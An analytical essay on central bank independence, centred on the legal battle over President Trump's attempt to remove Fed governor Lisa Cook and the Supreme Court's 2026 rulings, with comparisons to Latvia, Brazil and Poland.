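The Federal Reserve, or Fed, consists of twelve regional banks, which commercial banks own, and a board of seven governors in Washington. The president nominates the governors and the Senate confirms them. They serve 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a president who waits for terms to end can fill two seats in four years and needs two full terms to appoint a majority. Governors often leave early, which lets a president fill seats faster.

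By law, a governor serves the full term "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". The law does not define "cause". Congress dropped this clause by accident in 1933 and restored it in 1935. No president tried to fire a governor before 2025, even during those two years.

The president also chooses one of the governors to serve as chair for four years, again with the Senate's consent. After that, the former chair may stay on as an ordinary governor until the 14-year term ends.

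A larger body, the Federal Open Market Committee, sets interest rates. Its twelve voting members are the seven governors, the president of the New York regional bank and four of the other eleven regional presidents, who take turns. The regional banks choose their own presidents, subject to the governors' approval. A US president who wanted to control interest rates through appointments would therefore need the votes of all seven governors, or of some governors and a few regional presidents, whom the White House does not appoint.

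A majority of four governors would still be a large step towards control. The board can remove regional presidents, and it alone sets the interest rate that the Fed pays commercial banks on their deposits. That rate is the main tool for keeping market rates where the committee wants them. No board has used these powers to override the committee, but they help explain why a single seat could be worth a long legal fight.

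### The letter of August 2025

Earlier presidents had pressed the Fed for lower rates, as Richard Nixon did with its chair, Arthur Burns. Trump did so in public. By August 2025, the Fed had not cut rates since December 2024.

On 20 August William Pulte, Trump's appointee as head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud in 2021, the year before she joined the Fed. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Trump wrote on social media less than 30 minutes later that "Cook must resign, now!!!" She refused. On 25 August Trump sent her a letter saying that she was fired because she "may have made false statements" in mortgage agreements, and that this showed at least "gross negligence".

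Cook borrowed $203,000 on 18 June 2021 to buy a property in Michigan, and allegedly stated in the loan agreement that it would be her principal residence for at least a year. Fourteen days later she borrowed $540,000 for a property in Georgia and allegedly made the same commitment. Lenders often charge less for loans on a principal residence, and deliberately making a false statement to get such a loan is a federal crime.

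Cook denies committing fraud. A loan estimate for the Georgia property described it as a vacation home, and she had listed it as a second home on a security-clearance form, which suggests that she was not hiding its purpose. Pulte had made similar accusations against two prominent Democrats who had clashed with Trump, while several members of Trump's cabinet also had mortgages on two "primary" residences. These facts don't settle whether Cook's mortgage agreements were accurate, but they give some reason to doubt that the accusation came from an ordinary check for mortgage fraud. Prosecutors had still not charged her by October 2026 (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*).

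Cook's seat mattered because another governor had just resigned early. Trump had appointed two of the seven governors in his first term. He could have had four appointees by filling the vacant seat and Cook's, and the day after the letter he said publicly that he would soon have a majority.

Cook sued on 28 August. On 9 September a federal judge, Jia Cobb, ordered the Fed to let her keep working while the case continued. Cobb held that "cause" covered only a governor's conduct in office, and that Trump had probably violated Cook's constitutional right to due process by not giving her a hearing. Six days later an appeals court left the order in place by two votes to one. Cook attended the committee's meeting that week and voted for a rate cut.

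### What the Supreme Court decided

The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend Cobb's order. The justices left Cook in office while they considered the request, heard arguments in January 2026 and refused it on 29 June by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, formally decided only that the government was unlikely to win its appeal, but he also settled most of the legal rules for the rest of the case.

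| Question | The government's position | The majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can courts review whether the president had cause? | No, except perhaps when he gives no cause at all | Yes, though with some deference to him |
| What counts as cause? | Any concern about conduct, ability, fitness or competence | Only something substantial, which the majority did not fully define |
| Must a governor have notice and a chance to respond? | No, and Trump's social media post provided both anyway | Yes, before the president decides |
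| Can a court keep a governor in office during the lawsuit? | No, it can at most award back pay later | Yes, if the governor has a strong enough claim |
| Is the protection constitutional? | It did not dispute this | Yes |

Roberts wrote that accepting any one of the government's first three arguments, about cause, review and reinstatement, would in effect let the president fire governors at will. A strict definition of cause gives governors little protection if no court can apply it, as Turkey's governors found, or if review comes too late, as Sanusi found in Nigeria. Under the government's theory, Cook might have won her case in 2028 and received her unpaid salary, but someone else would have cast her votes in the meantime.

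The majority based its decision on the lack of a hearing. In 1901 the Supreme Court had said that "notice and hearing are essential" before the removal of an officer who serves a fixed period, and it repeated this in 1903. Roberts reasoned that Congress had this rule in mind when it created the Fed ten years later. To comply, the president need only explain the evidence, provide some way to respond and set a deadline. He need not meet the governor or hold anything like a trial, and an exchange of documents may be enough. Roberts contrasted this with the more formal "committee of inquiry" that President William Howard Taft had set up before firing two customs officials.

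Cook had argued that "cause" covered only poor performance in office and ineligibility for the post. The majority found this definition too strict and the government's too loose. Roberts wrote that courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to a governor's duties, and whether it shows unfitness for the job or is an excuse to install a "more congenial" replacement. Otherwise any past mistake could become a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted.

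The majority did not apply this test to Cook because it had no reliable facts. The court record did not even contain the mortgage documents. Either side could win under the test. A governor helps to regulate banks, so deceiving a bank to get a cheaper loan would be closely related to the job. But the loans were private and predated her appointment, and a careless answer on a form is much less serious than fraud. The question about a congenial replacement also makes the president's motives relevant, and Trump had repeatedly demanded lower rates.

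Roberts read the lower court's order as blocking the dismissal in the August letter, but wrote in footnote 8 that it did not "forbid the President from trying again, if he chooses to do so". If Trump tried again, Cook could go back to court.

### The four dissenters

Justice Clarence Thomas would have let Trump remove Cook immediately. He pointed out that dozens of federal laws explicitly require notice and a hearing before a dismissal, including one that Congress passed weeks before it restored the Fed's for-cause clause in 1935. The Fed's law contains no such words. He dismissed the sentence from 1901 as a passing remark in a case that the fired official lost.

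Thomas's reading of the text is simpler. But the government had conceded that a law listing specific causes for removal carries an unwritten right to a hearing, and that right rests on the same sentence from 1901. The sentence covers fixed terms as well as listed causes, so it was hard for the government to accept only the part about listed causes.

Thomas also argued that the protection was unconstitutional, because the Constitution gives all executive power to the president and the Fed's board exercises much of it. The board can, for example, ban people from working in banking and fine banks $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules. The majority had defended the Fed as the heir to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and largely put under private directors. Thomas replied that those were banks, with no power to regulate anyone,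 and that the Fed's founders had copied Germany's central bank and ridiculed the American system.

The Second Bank also shows the limits of such protection. The president could appoint and remove only five of its 25 directors, but its charter needed renewal, and Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal in 1832 without having to dismiss any directors. The Fed's independence has no expiry date, so a president who wants to end it by law needs Congress to act.

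Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected mainly to how much the majority had decided. He thought the Court should have issued a brief ruling in the autumn of 2025 on the two points that Cobb had addressed, and that she had been wrong on both. Instead, the case had stalled for nine months while the Court answered hard questions that lower courts had barely considered.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the majority had gone too far, and she argued that its result did not match its reasoning. Cobb's order prohibited removing Cook "on the basis of the grounds stated" in the August letter, which were mortgage fraud. Read plainly, the order barred Trump from firing her for mortgage fraud even after a full hearing, yet Roberts said that he could try. Barrett seems right about the wording. The majority answered that neither party read the order so broadly, and that if it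 was overbroad, the remedy would be to narrow it rather than let Trump remove Cook at once.

The Fed's constitutional position is stronger than the five-to-four vote suggests. Only Thomas concluded that the Fed's for-cause removal protection was unconstitutional. Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett would have left the question for another case.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the justices voted six to three to end similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, one of its commissioners, without claiming cause. Roberts also wrote this opinion, which overruled a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*. Congress had relied on that precedent for 90 years when it created agencies whose heads the president could not freely dismiss.

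Roberts reasoned broadly that the president must control the FTC because it "unquestionably exercises executive power", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Justice Sonia Sotomayor's objection that this would upset many agencies that Congress designed to rely on nonpartisan expertise, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law specialist, told the newspaper that the ruling could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees.

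The two decisions are hard to reconcile because the Fed also enforces rules against private companies. Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. The best answer available to Roberts is that Americans have kept control of money at a distance from the president since the founding, which they have not done with consumer protection. That may justify protecting the Fed's governors when they set interest rates, but it is a much weaker reason to protect them when they set debit card fees. Roberts also warned that Congress might not be able to give the Fed new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

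Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. The other three votes for Cook came from justices who would also have protected the FTC. Kavanaugh gave a practical reason for settling the Fed's status at once. If the justices had left it open after *Slaughter*, he argued, the president might have tried to fire several governors at will, and even temporary doubt could have caused economic turmoil.

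The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far to the rule that presidents can remove high-level executive officers at will. The Supreme Court left open whether some other officers, such as Tax Court judges, are also exceptions. The report infers that an agency seeking similar treatment may need a counterpart from the founding era. Agencies that deal with problems that didn't exist in 1791 would struggle to find one.

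### The case for presidential control

Solicitor General John Sauer, who argued the administration's case before the Supreme Court, accepted that the Fed had a long tradition of setting monetary policy independently and that a president could not fire a governor over a policy disagreement. But he said the president must be able to judge whether a governor is honest. According to the Court's transcript of the January hearing, Sauer argued that Cook had been at least "grossly negligent" in getting cheap loans for herself, and so should not be setting interest rates for the country.

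He had a reasonable point about the wording of the law. Congress had limited removal at other agencies to inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but it chose the looser word "cause" for the Fed, which implies that it meant to give the president more discretion. And if judges second-guess the president's opinion of an official's integrity, then unelected judges decide who stays in power. Judge Gregory Katsas, who dissented in the appeals court, thought that fraud was an excellent reason for removal, whenever it took place.

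This position is weak because it protects governors only from a president who admits he is firing them over policy. A president who wants lower rates can search a governor's past, find something that raises a "concern" about integrity and cite that instead. If no court can examine whether the stated reason is the real one, the ban on firing governors over policy does not stop him.

*Slaughter* rests on a bolder argument, that officials can answer to voters only by answering to the president, because voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Roberts's version, in which officials subject to removal remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". Thomas applied this to the Fed, writing that unaccountable experts might manage the economy better, but that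 the framers chose government by the people. He also doubted that the Fed's first century had gone as well as the majority implied. Trump made a simpler version of the argument during the 2024 campaign, when he said a president should have at least some say over interest rates.

The argument has force, because the people who set interest rates are not elected. But voters also elect Congress, which wrote the for-cause clause and can repeal it. The dispute is therefore about whether one elected branch can undo on its own what both agreed to in a law. Answering to voters also doesn't solve time inconsistency, which arises even when a government wants exactly what the public wants.

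### The second attempt to remove Cook

Trump used the opening that footnote 8 had left. In early August 2026, little more than a month after the justices ruled, the White House sent Cook a notice that he might dismiss her, with a three-week deadline for her reply. The notice and the time to respond already came close to the minimum that Roberts had described.

In October Trump went further and established a formal panel with the same name as Taft's. The White House's *Establishment of a Committee of Inquiry to Investigate Allegations of False Statements* (2026), a presidential memorandum, set it up. Its three members all come from the executive branch, as Breuninger (2026), in *Trump appoints committee to investigate statements by the Fed's Lisa Cook*, reported:

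- Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser;
- Keith Sonderling, acting head of the Office of Government Ethics;
- Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

The committee is to recommend whether there is cause to fire Cook, but Trump will make the decision. Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, called the committee "demonstrably biased" in a letter of 13 October and said that Cook could not attend the hearing planned for 5 November because she would be at meetings in Europe. The White House moved the hearing to 14 December.

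In a second letter, on 16 November, Lowell wrote that Cook would not take part in the White House hearing under the current rules. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* quoted him as saying she had "no legal obligation" to appear. He also said the process had a predetermined outcome, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) reported that she would reconsider if the White House changed the panel's membership and gave her time to examine the evidence. Lowell objected to Hassett in particular, saying he had prejudged the case. As of 5 December, the hearing had not taken place.

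Cook takes a risk by refusing to attend. Her first lawsuit succeeded because Trump had given her no real chance to respond, and he can now say that he offered one and she declined it. Roberts did not say that the people who hear a governor's defence must be independent of the president, and Taft's committee is a precedent for an inquiry set up by the president. Lowell can answer that a hearing whose result is already fixed gives her no real chance to respond. But judges may decide that a written reply would have been enough and that she was free to send one.

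Her argument is probably stronger on the question the majority left open, whether the allegation amounts to cause. Shortly before Trump created the committee, he blamed a "hostile" board for the Fed's failure to cut rates. That remark supports the claim that he wants a more congenial governor, though it does not make the mortgage allegation false.

In Argentina, Fernández got around a ruling on procedure within two months, but Trump has had a harder time. More than 15 months after his letter, Cook was still voting on interest rates, and any new dismissal will go before judges who must now apply a substantial standard. The delay itself also limits Trump's influence, because a president has only four years and a replacement cannot vote while Cook keeps her seat. But the uncertainty lasts as long as the dispute, and every other governor can see how much trouble a single accusation has caused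 Cook.

### The investigation of Powell

Trump made Powell chair in 2018, soon regretted it, and in 2025 talked openly about firing him. A Supreme Court order that May gave him a legal reason for caution. It let him remove officials at two other agencies for the time being, but made a point of describing the Fed as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity".

Criminal charges were another possible way to remove Powell. The cost of renovating the Fed's headquarters in Washington had risen to about $2.5 billion, and Powell had briefly answered questions about the project at a Senate hearing in June 2025. Some of Trump's allies accused him of misleading the senators. On 11 January 2026, ten days before the Supreme Court heard Cook's case, Powell announced that the Justice Department had served subpoenas on the Fed and was threatening him with criminal charges. He called the renovation a pretext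 and said the real issue was the Fed's refusal to set rates as the president wished. Trump said he had known nothing about the subpoenas.

A large overrun on a public building is a fair subject for scrutiny, and lying to Congress is a crime, but auditors and congressional committees usually handle building costs. In March a federal judge threw out the subpoenas, concluding that prosecutors had issued them mainly to pressure Powell to cut rates or resign.

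By then the investigation was already hindering Trump's effort to replace Powell. Powell's four-year term as chair would end in May, and Trump had nominated Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to succeed him. A nominee must normally get through the Senate's banking committee, where Republicans had 13 seats and Democrats 11. Thom Tillis, one of the Republicans, said he would oppose any nominee to the Fed until the Justice Department had resolved the Powell matter. If every Democrat also voted no, the committee would split 12 to 12 and the nomination would stall. Powell said he would stay on as chair until the Senate confirmed a successor, so a stalled nomination would keep him in the post longer.

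Tillis in effect held a veto, and his position was unusually secure. He had decided not to seek re-election in 2026, so Trump could not threaten him with a challenger in the Republican primary. The block might have failed if Tillis had planned to run again, or if his party had held two more seats on the committee.

The Justice Department closed the investigation in April. Tillis then dropped his opposition, and the Senate confirmed Warsh in May by 54 votes to 45. The judge's influence on the decision to close the investigation is hard to separate from Tillis's. The government could have appealed against the judge's order on the subpoenas, but an appeal would have taken months, and Tillis's opposition would have delayed Powell's replacement, which Trump badly wanted, by the same length of time.

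Powell then chose to stay on as a governor, which his separate 14-year term allows him to do until January 2028. Chairs nearly always leave the board when they step down, and the last to stay had been Marriner Eccles in 1948. Critics could reasonably complain that Powell was breaking this custom to deny the president an appointment, and defenders could reply that the administration had broken a more important one by threatening a central banker with prosecution. Warsh took a seat that another Trump appointee had held, so Trump still had only three appointees among the seven governors, not counting Powell. Powell might well have left if prosecutors had never pursued him, and Trump could then have had a majority of appointees without removing Cook.

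### Warsh and the rate rise of September 2026

Trump had said that he expected his new chair to lower interest rates. On 16 September 2026, less than two months before congressional elections, the committee raised them. The vote was unanimous, so Warsh and the other governors Trump had appointed all supported the increase.

This is evidence that a president cannot control the Fed just by choosing its chair, and it resembles the rate rises under Uysal in Turkey and Matolcsy in Hungary. Central bankers have their own reasons to resist pressure, because they will be blamed for the inflation that follows if they give in completely.

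But we can learn little about Warsh from one vote. The chair has only one of twelve votes, and a chair who expects to lose has a strong incentive to join the majority, because a public defeat would damage his authority at every later meeting. A unanimous result also hides any earlier bargaining. Warsh may have argued for the increase, or he may have persuaded his colleagues to make it later or smaller than they wanted. A new chair whom investors suspect of loyalty to the president also gains more than most from an early show of toughness.

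Warsh's vote for the increase is only weak evidence that he is independent. Suppose, for illustration, that an independent chair would have voted for it 95% of the time, and a compliant one 60% of the time, for the reasons just given. Someone who had thought Warsh equally likely to be either should then raise the probability that he is independent from 50% to about 61%.

A closer decision would be more informative, such as one made when inflation was near the 2% target, unemployment was rising slightly and the president was demanding a large cut before an election. A vote in which Warsh dissented, in either direction, would also be more informative. The September vote may be better evidence about the committee than about its chair. Trump blamed the rest of the board instead of Warsh for the lack of cuts. That lets him avoid admitting that he chose the wrong person, but it also reflects how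 the Fed works, since even a chair who wanted to please him would need six other votes.

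## Protections that held: Latvia, Brazil and Poland

Lisa Cook kept her seat because American judges enforced an American statute. Governors in Latvia, Brazil and Poland have also stayed in office against their governments' wishes. Latvia's governor relied on a European treaty, and Brazil's on a fixed term that the president could not easily shorten. Poland's governor has relied largely on a court whose rulings his opponents reject. Latvia's governor was later convicted of taking a bribe, and Poland's is accused of helping the party that appointed him, so these cases also show that strong protection can keep governors in office despite serious allegations against them.

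### Latvia: a suspension without evidence

In February 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption office detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, who had run the central bank since 2001, on suspicion of bribery. On 19 February it banned him from performing his duties while it investigated. The prime minister, Māris Kučinskis, wanted him to step down, but Rimšēvičs refused. He had about 22 months of his term left.

Latvia adopted the euro in 2014, so Rimšēvičs also helped set interest rates for the whole euro area as a member of the ECB's Governing Council. Reuters' *Latvia violated EU law in removing ECB policymaker court rules* reported that his suspension left the country without a vote there. Nothing suggests that Latvian ministers were trying to change monetary policy, and one vote among more than twenty would have given them little influence. But if an accusation alone were enough to suspend a governor, a government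 that wanted different interest rates could make one for that purpose.

Article 14.2 of the statute that governs the ECB and the national central banks allows a country to remove its governor only if the governor no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. The governor or the ECB can challenge a removal at the EU's Court of Justice, and in this case both did. This route is unusual, as Smits explains in *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*. People who think a national measure breaks EU law normally have to sue in a national court, which may then ask the EU court how to interpret the law, but a central bank governor can go directly to the EU court.

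The Court of Justice ruled for Rimšēvičs on 26 February 2019. It treated even a temporary ban from doing the job as a removal, according to The Baltic Times' *European Court of Justice annuls decision suspending Bank of Latvia president Rimsevics* (2019). Nigeria's presidents had exploited the opposite view, that a suspended governor is still the governor. The judges accepted that a country may need to suspend a governor during an investigation, but only if it has "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct. They had asked Latvia for supporting documents at the hearing, but The Baltic Times' *Rimsevics returns to work at Bank of Latvia* reported that nothing it then sent contained any evidence for the accusations.

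The Court also annulled the Latvian decision instead of telling Latvia to reconsider it. The new prime minister, Krišjānis Kariņš, said in LETA's *Eu Court's Ruling in Rimsevics Case Was Unexpected Precedent* that Latvian lawyers had assumed the case was outside the Court's jurisdiction.

Latvia's parliament could not repeal the rule the way Argentina's Congress had changed its central bank's charter. The statute is a protocol to the EU treaties, so all 28 member states at the time would have had to approve and ratify a change to Article 14.2. Parliament could have rewritten Latvia's own central bank law, but EU law would have prevailed wherever the two conflicted. Latvia could not have escaped the rule on its own without leaving the EU. The same rule had protected András Simor in Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party outvoted him instead of dismissing him.

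The remedy was slow, though. Rimšēvičs lost a year of the 22 months left in his term, then returned to work and served until it ended in December 2019.

In December 2023 the Riga District Court found former governor Rimšēvičs guilty of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison. The court also banned him from public office for five years and confiscated about €25,000 and several properties, according to Central Banking's *Latvian ex-governor Rimšēvičs sentenced to six years in prison*. He denied the charges, and the verdict could be appealed, according to The Baltic Times' *First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president* (2023).

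If the verdict is right, the treaty put a corrupt official back in charge of a central bank for ten months. But the Court of Justice never found him innocent, and Latvia could have kept him suspended by providing some evidence, which is a low standard. Perhaps investigators did not want to reveal their case too early. If that excused them from providing evidence, any government could suspend a governor by opening an investigation and declaring the evidence secret.

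### Brazil: a governor chosen by the last president

Until 2021, Brazil's president could dismiss the head of the central bank at any time. A law passed in February of that year gave the governor and the eight other members of the board four-year terms. The governor's term begins on 1 January of the third year of a president's term, so a new president serves two years with the governor the predecessor chose. Two of the other seats are due for appointment each year.

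The law allows removal for illness, for certain criminal or misconduct convictions and for "proven and recurrent" poor performance in meeting the bank's objectives. The National Monetary Council must propose any removal for poor performance, and 41 of the 81 senators must approve it. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's Workers' Party opposed the law and challenged it in the Supreme Court, which upheld it by eight votes to two.

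Lula became president in January 2023 and inherited a central bank governor, Roberto Campos Neto, whom his rival Jair Bolsonaro had appointed. Lula called the 13.75% policy rate shameful, and said it was nonsense to think that an independent governor would do better than one who answered to the president. In June 2024 he accused Campos Neto of taking a political side and working to harm the country.

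He had some grounds for both complaints. Annual inflation fell to about 3% in June 2023, more than ten percentage points below the policy rate. Campos Neto had also voted in the 2022 election wearing the yellow football shirt that Bolsonaro's supporters had adopted. But the bank's rate increases under Campos Neto make it unlikely that he was trying to help Bolsonaro. It raised its rate from 2% in March 2021 to 13.75% in August 2022, two months before the election, which Bolsonaro narrowly lost.

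Lula never tried to remove Campos Neto. Lula's finance and planning ministers held two of the three seats on the National Monetary Council (Campos Neto held the other), so they could have proposed his removal. Senate approval would have been harder to get, and the legal ground for removal did not fit Lula's complaint well. Inflation had exceeded the bank's target in 2021 and 2022, which suggests that interest rates had been too low, but Lula wanted them even lower.

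Lula also had less reason to fight than Cristina Fernández did in Argentina, because he could replace Campos Neto within two years without breaking any rule. In the meantime he filled other board seats as they came up. His first two appointees joined in July 2023, and one of them, Gabriel Galípolo, had been deputy to Lula's finance minister.

| Meeting | Head of the bank | New policy rate | Vote |
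|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Campos Neto | 13.25% | 5 to 4; Campos Neto and Lula's two appointees backed the larger cut |
| May 2024 | Campos Neto | 10.5% | 5 to 4; Lula's four appointees wanted a larger cut |
| September 2024 | Campos Neto | 10.75% | Unanimous |
| December 2024 | Campos Neto | 12.25% | Unanimous |
| March 2025 | Galípolo | 14.25% | Unanimous |
| June 2025 | Galípolo | 15% | Unanimous |

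The May 2024 split worried investors because Lula's appointees had voted as a bloc and his choice would take over in January 2025. After Galípolo took over, with Lula's appointees holding seven of the nine seats, the board raised the policy rate to 15%, the highest since 2006, and kept it there for the rest of 2025. Lula still complained about high rates, but he blamed the first increases on Campos Neto. That was partly fair, because in December 2024, while Campos Neto was still in charge, the board had announced that it expected two more increases of a full point each. But Galípolo had voted for that announcement, and the board went on to raise the rate by more than it had announced.

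Like Kevin Warsh at the Federal Reserve, Galípolo may have had to look tough because investors doubted him. Brazil's currency had fallen to a record low of more than six to the dollar in December 2024, and inflation was above target. Still, a year of very high rates is stronger evidence than one vote. It also weakens the argument that Campos Neto's policy had been partisan, since Lula's own appointee set rates even higher when inflation rose.

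The fixed term worked as its designers intended, at least in these years. It did not stop Lula from pressing the bank in public, and an absolute majority of both houses could have amended it. Lula said in early 2023 that he would wait for Campos Neto's term to end before judging whether independence had been worthwhile. He lost little by waiting, and by the time he had his own governor, he had reasons to leave the bank alone because of what was happening to the currency.

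### Poland: who may put the governor on trial

Adam Glapiński, an old associate of Law and Justice (PiS) leader Jarosław Kaczyński, has led the National Bank of Poland since 2016. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, gave him a second six-year term in May 2022 by 234 votes to 223, when inflation had just passed 12%, according to Central Banking's *Polish MPs confirm Glapiński for second term*. After the October 2023 election, PiS lost power to a coalition led by Donald Tusk, who had promised during the campaign to remove Glapiński.

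Polish law gives no politician the power to dismiss the central bank governor. One of the few ways to remove one is through the State Tribunal, a special court for senior officials, which can ban a person from senior public posts. But under the law, an official's suspension began as soon as the Sejm referred the case, before any trial. Referring a governor required only an absolute majority, meaning more votes in favour than votes against and abstentions combined. A coalition with 241 of the 460 seats could therefore have suspended Glapiński by itself.

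On 11 January 2024 the Constitutional Tribunal, a different court, closed that route. It noted that the Sejm needs three-fifths of all its members, or 276 votes, to send a government minister to the State Tribunal. It reasoned that the governor should be at least as hard to suspend, because the constitution gives the governor a fixed term and gives ministers none. The court's summary, *The procedure for holding the President of the National Bank of Poland*, adds that the Sejm must not consider any such motion against the governor until it has changed the law.

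That is a sensible reading of the constitution, and the two judges who partly dissented accepted most of it. The problem is the case's ties to PiS. The party's deputies brought it after losing the election, and the lead judge, Krystyna Pawłowicz, was a former PiS deputy. Tusk's government regards the court as captured, according to The Irish Times' *Poland risks ECB row over move against central bank president* (2024). In August 2024 the same court ruled against the parliamentary committee that was to examine the charges, and the coalition ignored the ruling. Notes from Poland (2024) reported that the government had published none of the court's judgments since April 2024, which kept them from taking legal effect.

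Before anyone filed a motion, ECB president Christine Lagarde wrote to Glapiński that any measure affecting his ability to do his job "may, if not lawful, affect your independence" (ECB, 2023). If the Sejm voted to prosecute him, which would suspend him, he could go to the Court of Justice under Article 14.2, which protects him even though Poland does not use the euro. Lagarde took no view on whether he had done anything wrong. Under the Latvian ruling, Poland would have to produce evidence of serious misconduct.

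### The charges

In March 2024, 191 deputies signed a motion accusing Glapiński of eight violations, according to WBJ. The most important concern four matters:

- In 2020 and 2021 the bank bought about 144 billion zloty of government and state-guaranteed bonds. The deputies call this indirect financing of the budget deficit, which the constitution forbids, and say that Glapiński lacked proper authority from the Monetary Policy Council, the body that sets interest rates.
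- They say he intervened in currency markets without proper authority from the bank's management board.
- The bank led the finance minister to expect a profit for 2023 and then made a large loss.
- They accuse him of taking sides politically. Their main example is the council's decision to cut the policy rate by 0.75 points on 6 September 2023, when inflation was about 10% and the election was 39 days away.

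Badohal reported that Glapiński called the charges "baseless". Six council members signed a letter condemning Tusk's plan, and three others called on Glapiński to explain the profit forecast, according to Central Banking's *Polish MPC splits over legal process against governor*.

The parliamentary committee heard more than 50 witnesses and voted on 9 October 2026 to recommend a referral. Rzeczpospolita's *Co dalej z Adamem Glapińskim?* (2026) gives the arguments on each side. The committee's rapporteur, Patryk Gabriel, said that Glapiński had ignored its work for two years, and that his visits to PiS headquarters made the rate cut look worse. Iwona Arent of PiS said that no witness had confirmed the charges. Another opposition deputy, Krzysztof Szczucki, argued that the bank, like other European central banks, had bought its bonds from investors and not from the government, and that the board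 had made most of the disputed decisions collectively.

Szczucki has a good case on the bonds. Buying government debt from investors is a normal tool when interest rates are near zero, and whether it amounts to monetary financing depends largely on why the bank did it. The rate cut is more suspicious, but inflation was falling fast and reached 2% the following March, so the council could defend it on economic grounds. Neither charge resembles taking a bribe. The charge about the profit forecast might be the easiest to test, since a court could compare what Glapiński told the minister with what the bank's staff had told him.

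### A vote that has not happened

The bank's leadership announced on 4 November that the Sejm's vote would not affect its work. Rzeczpospolita's *W Sejmie szykuje się głosowanie. NBP wydał stanowcze oświadczenie ws. Glapińskiego* (2026) found support for this in the official text of the law, under which the suspension rule lost its force on 26 January 2024 insofar as it let an absolute majority suspend the governor. Glapiński could therefore keep working even if the coalition voted to refer him. If the coalition then treated him as suspended, lawyers could dispute the validity of everything he signed.

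The Sejm was due to vote in late November. On 1 December its speaker, Włodzimierz Czarzasty, said it would not take up the motion that month, according to Interia Biznes' *Głosowanie odroczone. Czarzasty potwierdza decyzję w sprawie prezesa NBP* (2026). Two days later Glapiński called the accusation "idiotic", according to Money.pl's *Trybunał Stanu dla prezesa NBP?* (2026). His term runs until June 2028.

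The Constitutional Tribunal's ruling only partly explains why Glapiński is still in office. Coalition politicians reject the court's authority, so by their own reading of the law they have had enough votes all along. The committee's long investigation caused part of the delay, and fear of the consequences probably matters too. An expert interviewed by the news site Money.pl took the charges seriously but doubted that they justified more turbulence around the bank (*"Ryzyko destabilizacji". Ekspert odradza Trybunał dla Glapińskiego*, 2026). Tusk would also risk a defeat at the Court of Justice, which would be awkward for a government that came to power promising to restore the rule of law.

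### The objection: protection for the wrong person

The rules that protect Glapiński would equally protect a governor who refused to help a governing party and one who cut rates to help it. Whichever he is, Poles who voted for Tusk in 2023 because he promised a new governor have not got one. The Sejm they elected may never choose a governor, because it is due to sit only until 2027. The votes of 234 deputies were enough to give Glapiński six years in office, but under the Constitutional Tribunal's interpretation, putting him on trial takes 276.

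Neither ground for dismissal in Article 14.2 clearly covers incompetence. Under Glapiński, the bank kept its policy rate at 0.1% until October 2021, when inflation was about 6%. Inflation passed 18% in early 2023. Many central banks reacted late, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine hit Poland hard, so this record does not prove incompetence. Even if it did, the law would offer no remedy before 2028.

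A central bank also has powers beyond setting interest rates. In November 2026 the National Bank of Poland froze the Constitutional Tribunal's accounts during a dispute over who leads that court (Notes from Poland, *Poland's central bank freezes constitutional court's accounts amid leadership dispute*, 2026). A bank that receives conflicting instructions about an account may have good reason to freeze it, but an official whom voters cannot remove was deciding whether a court could spend its money. Central Banking's *NBP freezes court payments amid political standoff* (2026) said the decision raised "fresh questions" about the bank's neutrality.

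### Tucker's reply

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, takes this objection seriously in *Unelected Power* (2018). He argues that insulating officials from politics is legitimate only under strict conditions. Legislators should be able to state a goal clearly enough to check whether the agency meets it, and the public's preferences about that goal should be reasonably settled. The goal should be one that politicians struggle to stick to themselves, which is the time inconsistency problem. The agency should not make major choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses.

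Tucker adds that the law should set such an agency's purposes and the limits of its powers, and that a committee whose members each have one vote should make its decisions. He says the agency should publish the principles it follows and enough of its reasoning for outsiders to judge its performance and whether the arrangement itself is a good one. Legislators should also decide in advance what happens in an emergency, so that officials do not extend their own powers under pressure. Officials then decide only how to reach a goal that voters control. As a further safeguard, Article 14.2 allows removal for serious misconduct, with judges checking the evidence.

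In Poland, two of the charges would be much easier to settle if the law had specified when the central bank may buy government bonds and who must approve the purchases. Collective decisions also limit what one partisan can do. Members of Glapiński's management board were trying to reduce his discretionary powers in December 2025, according to MNI's *Zloty inches higher shrugs off NBP developments* (2025).

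But the reply works less well against a clever partisan than against an obvious one. A governor who wants to help a party can usually find a respectable economic reason for a rate cut, and publishing that reason does not reveal the motive. Colleagues from the same party may find the reason convincing. A mandate also cannot stay as narrow as Tucker wants, because interest rates always shift money between savers and borrowers, as Fernández-Albertos stressed, and in a crisis governments want central banks to do more than lawmakers foresaw.

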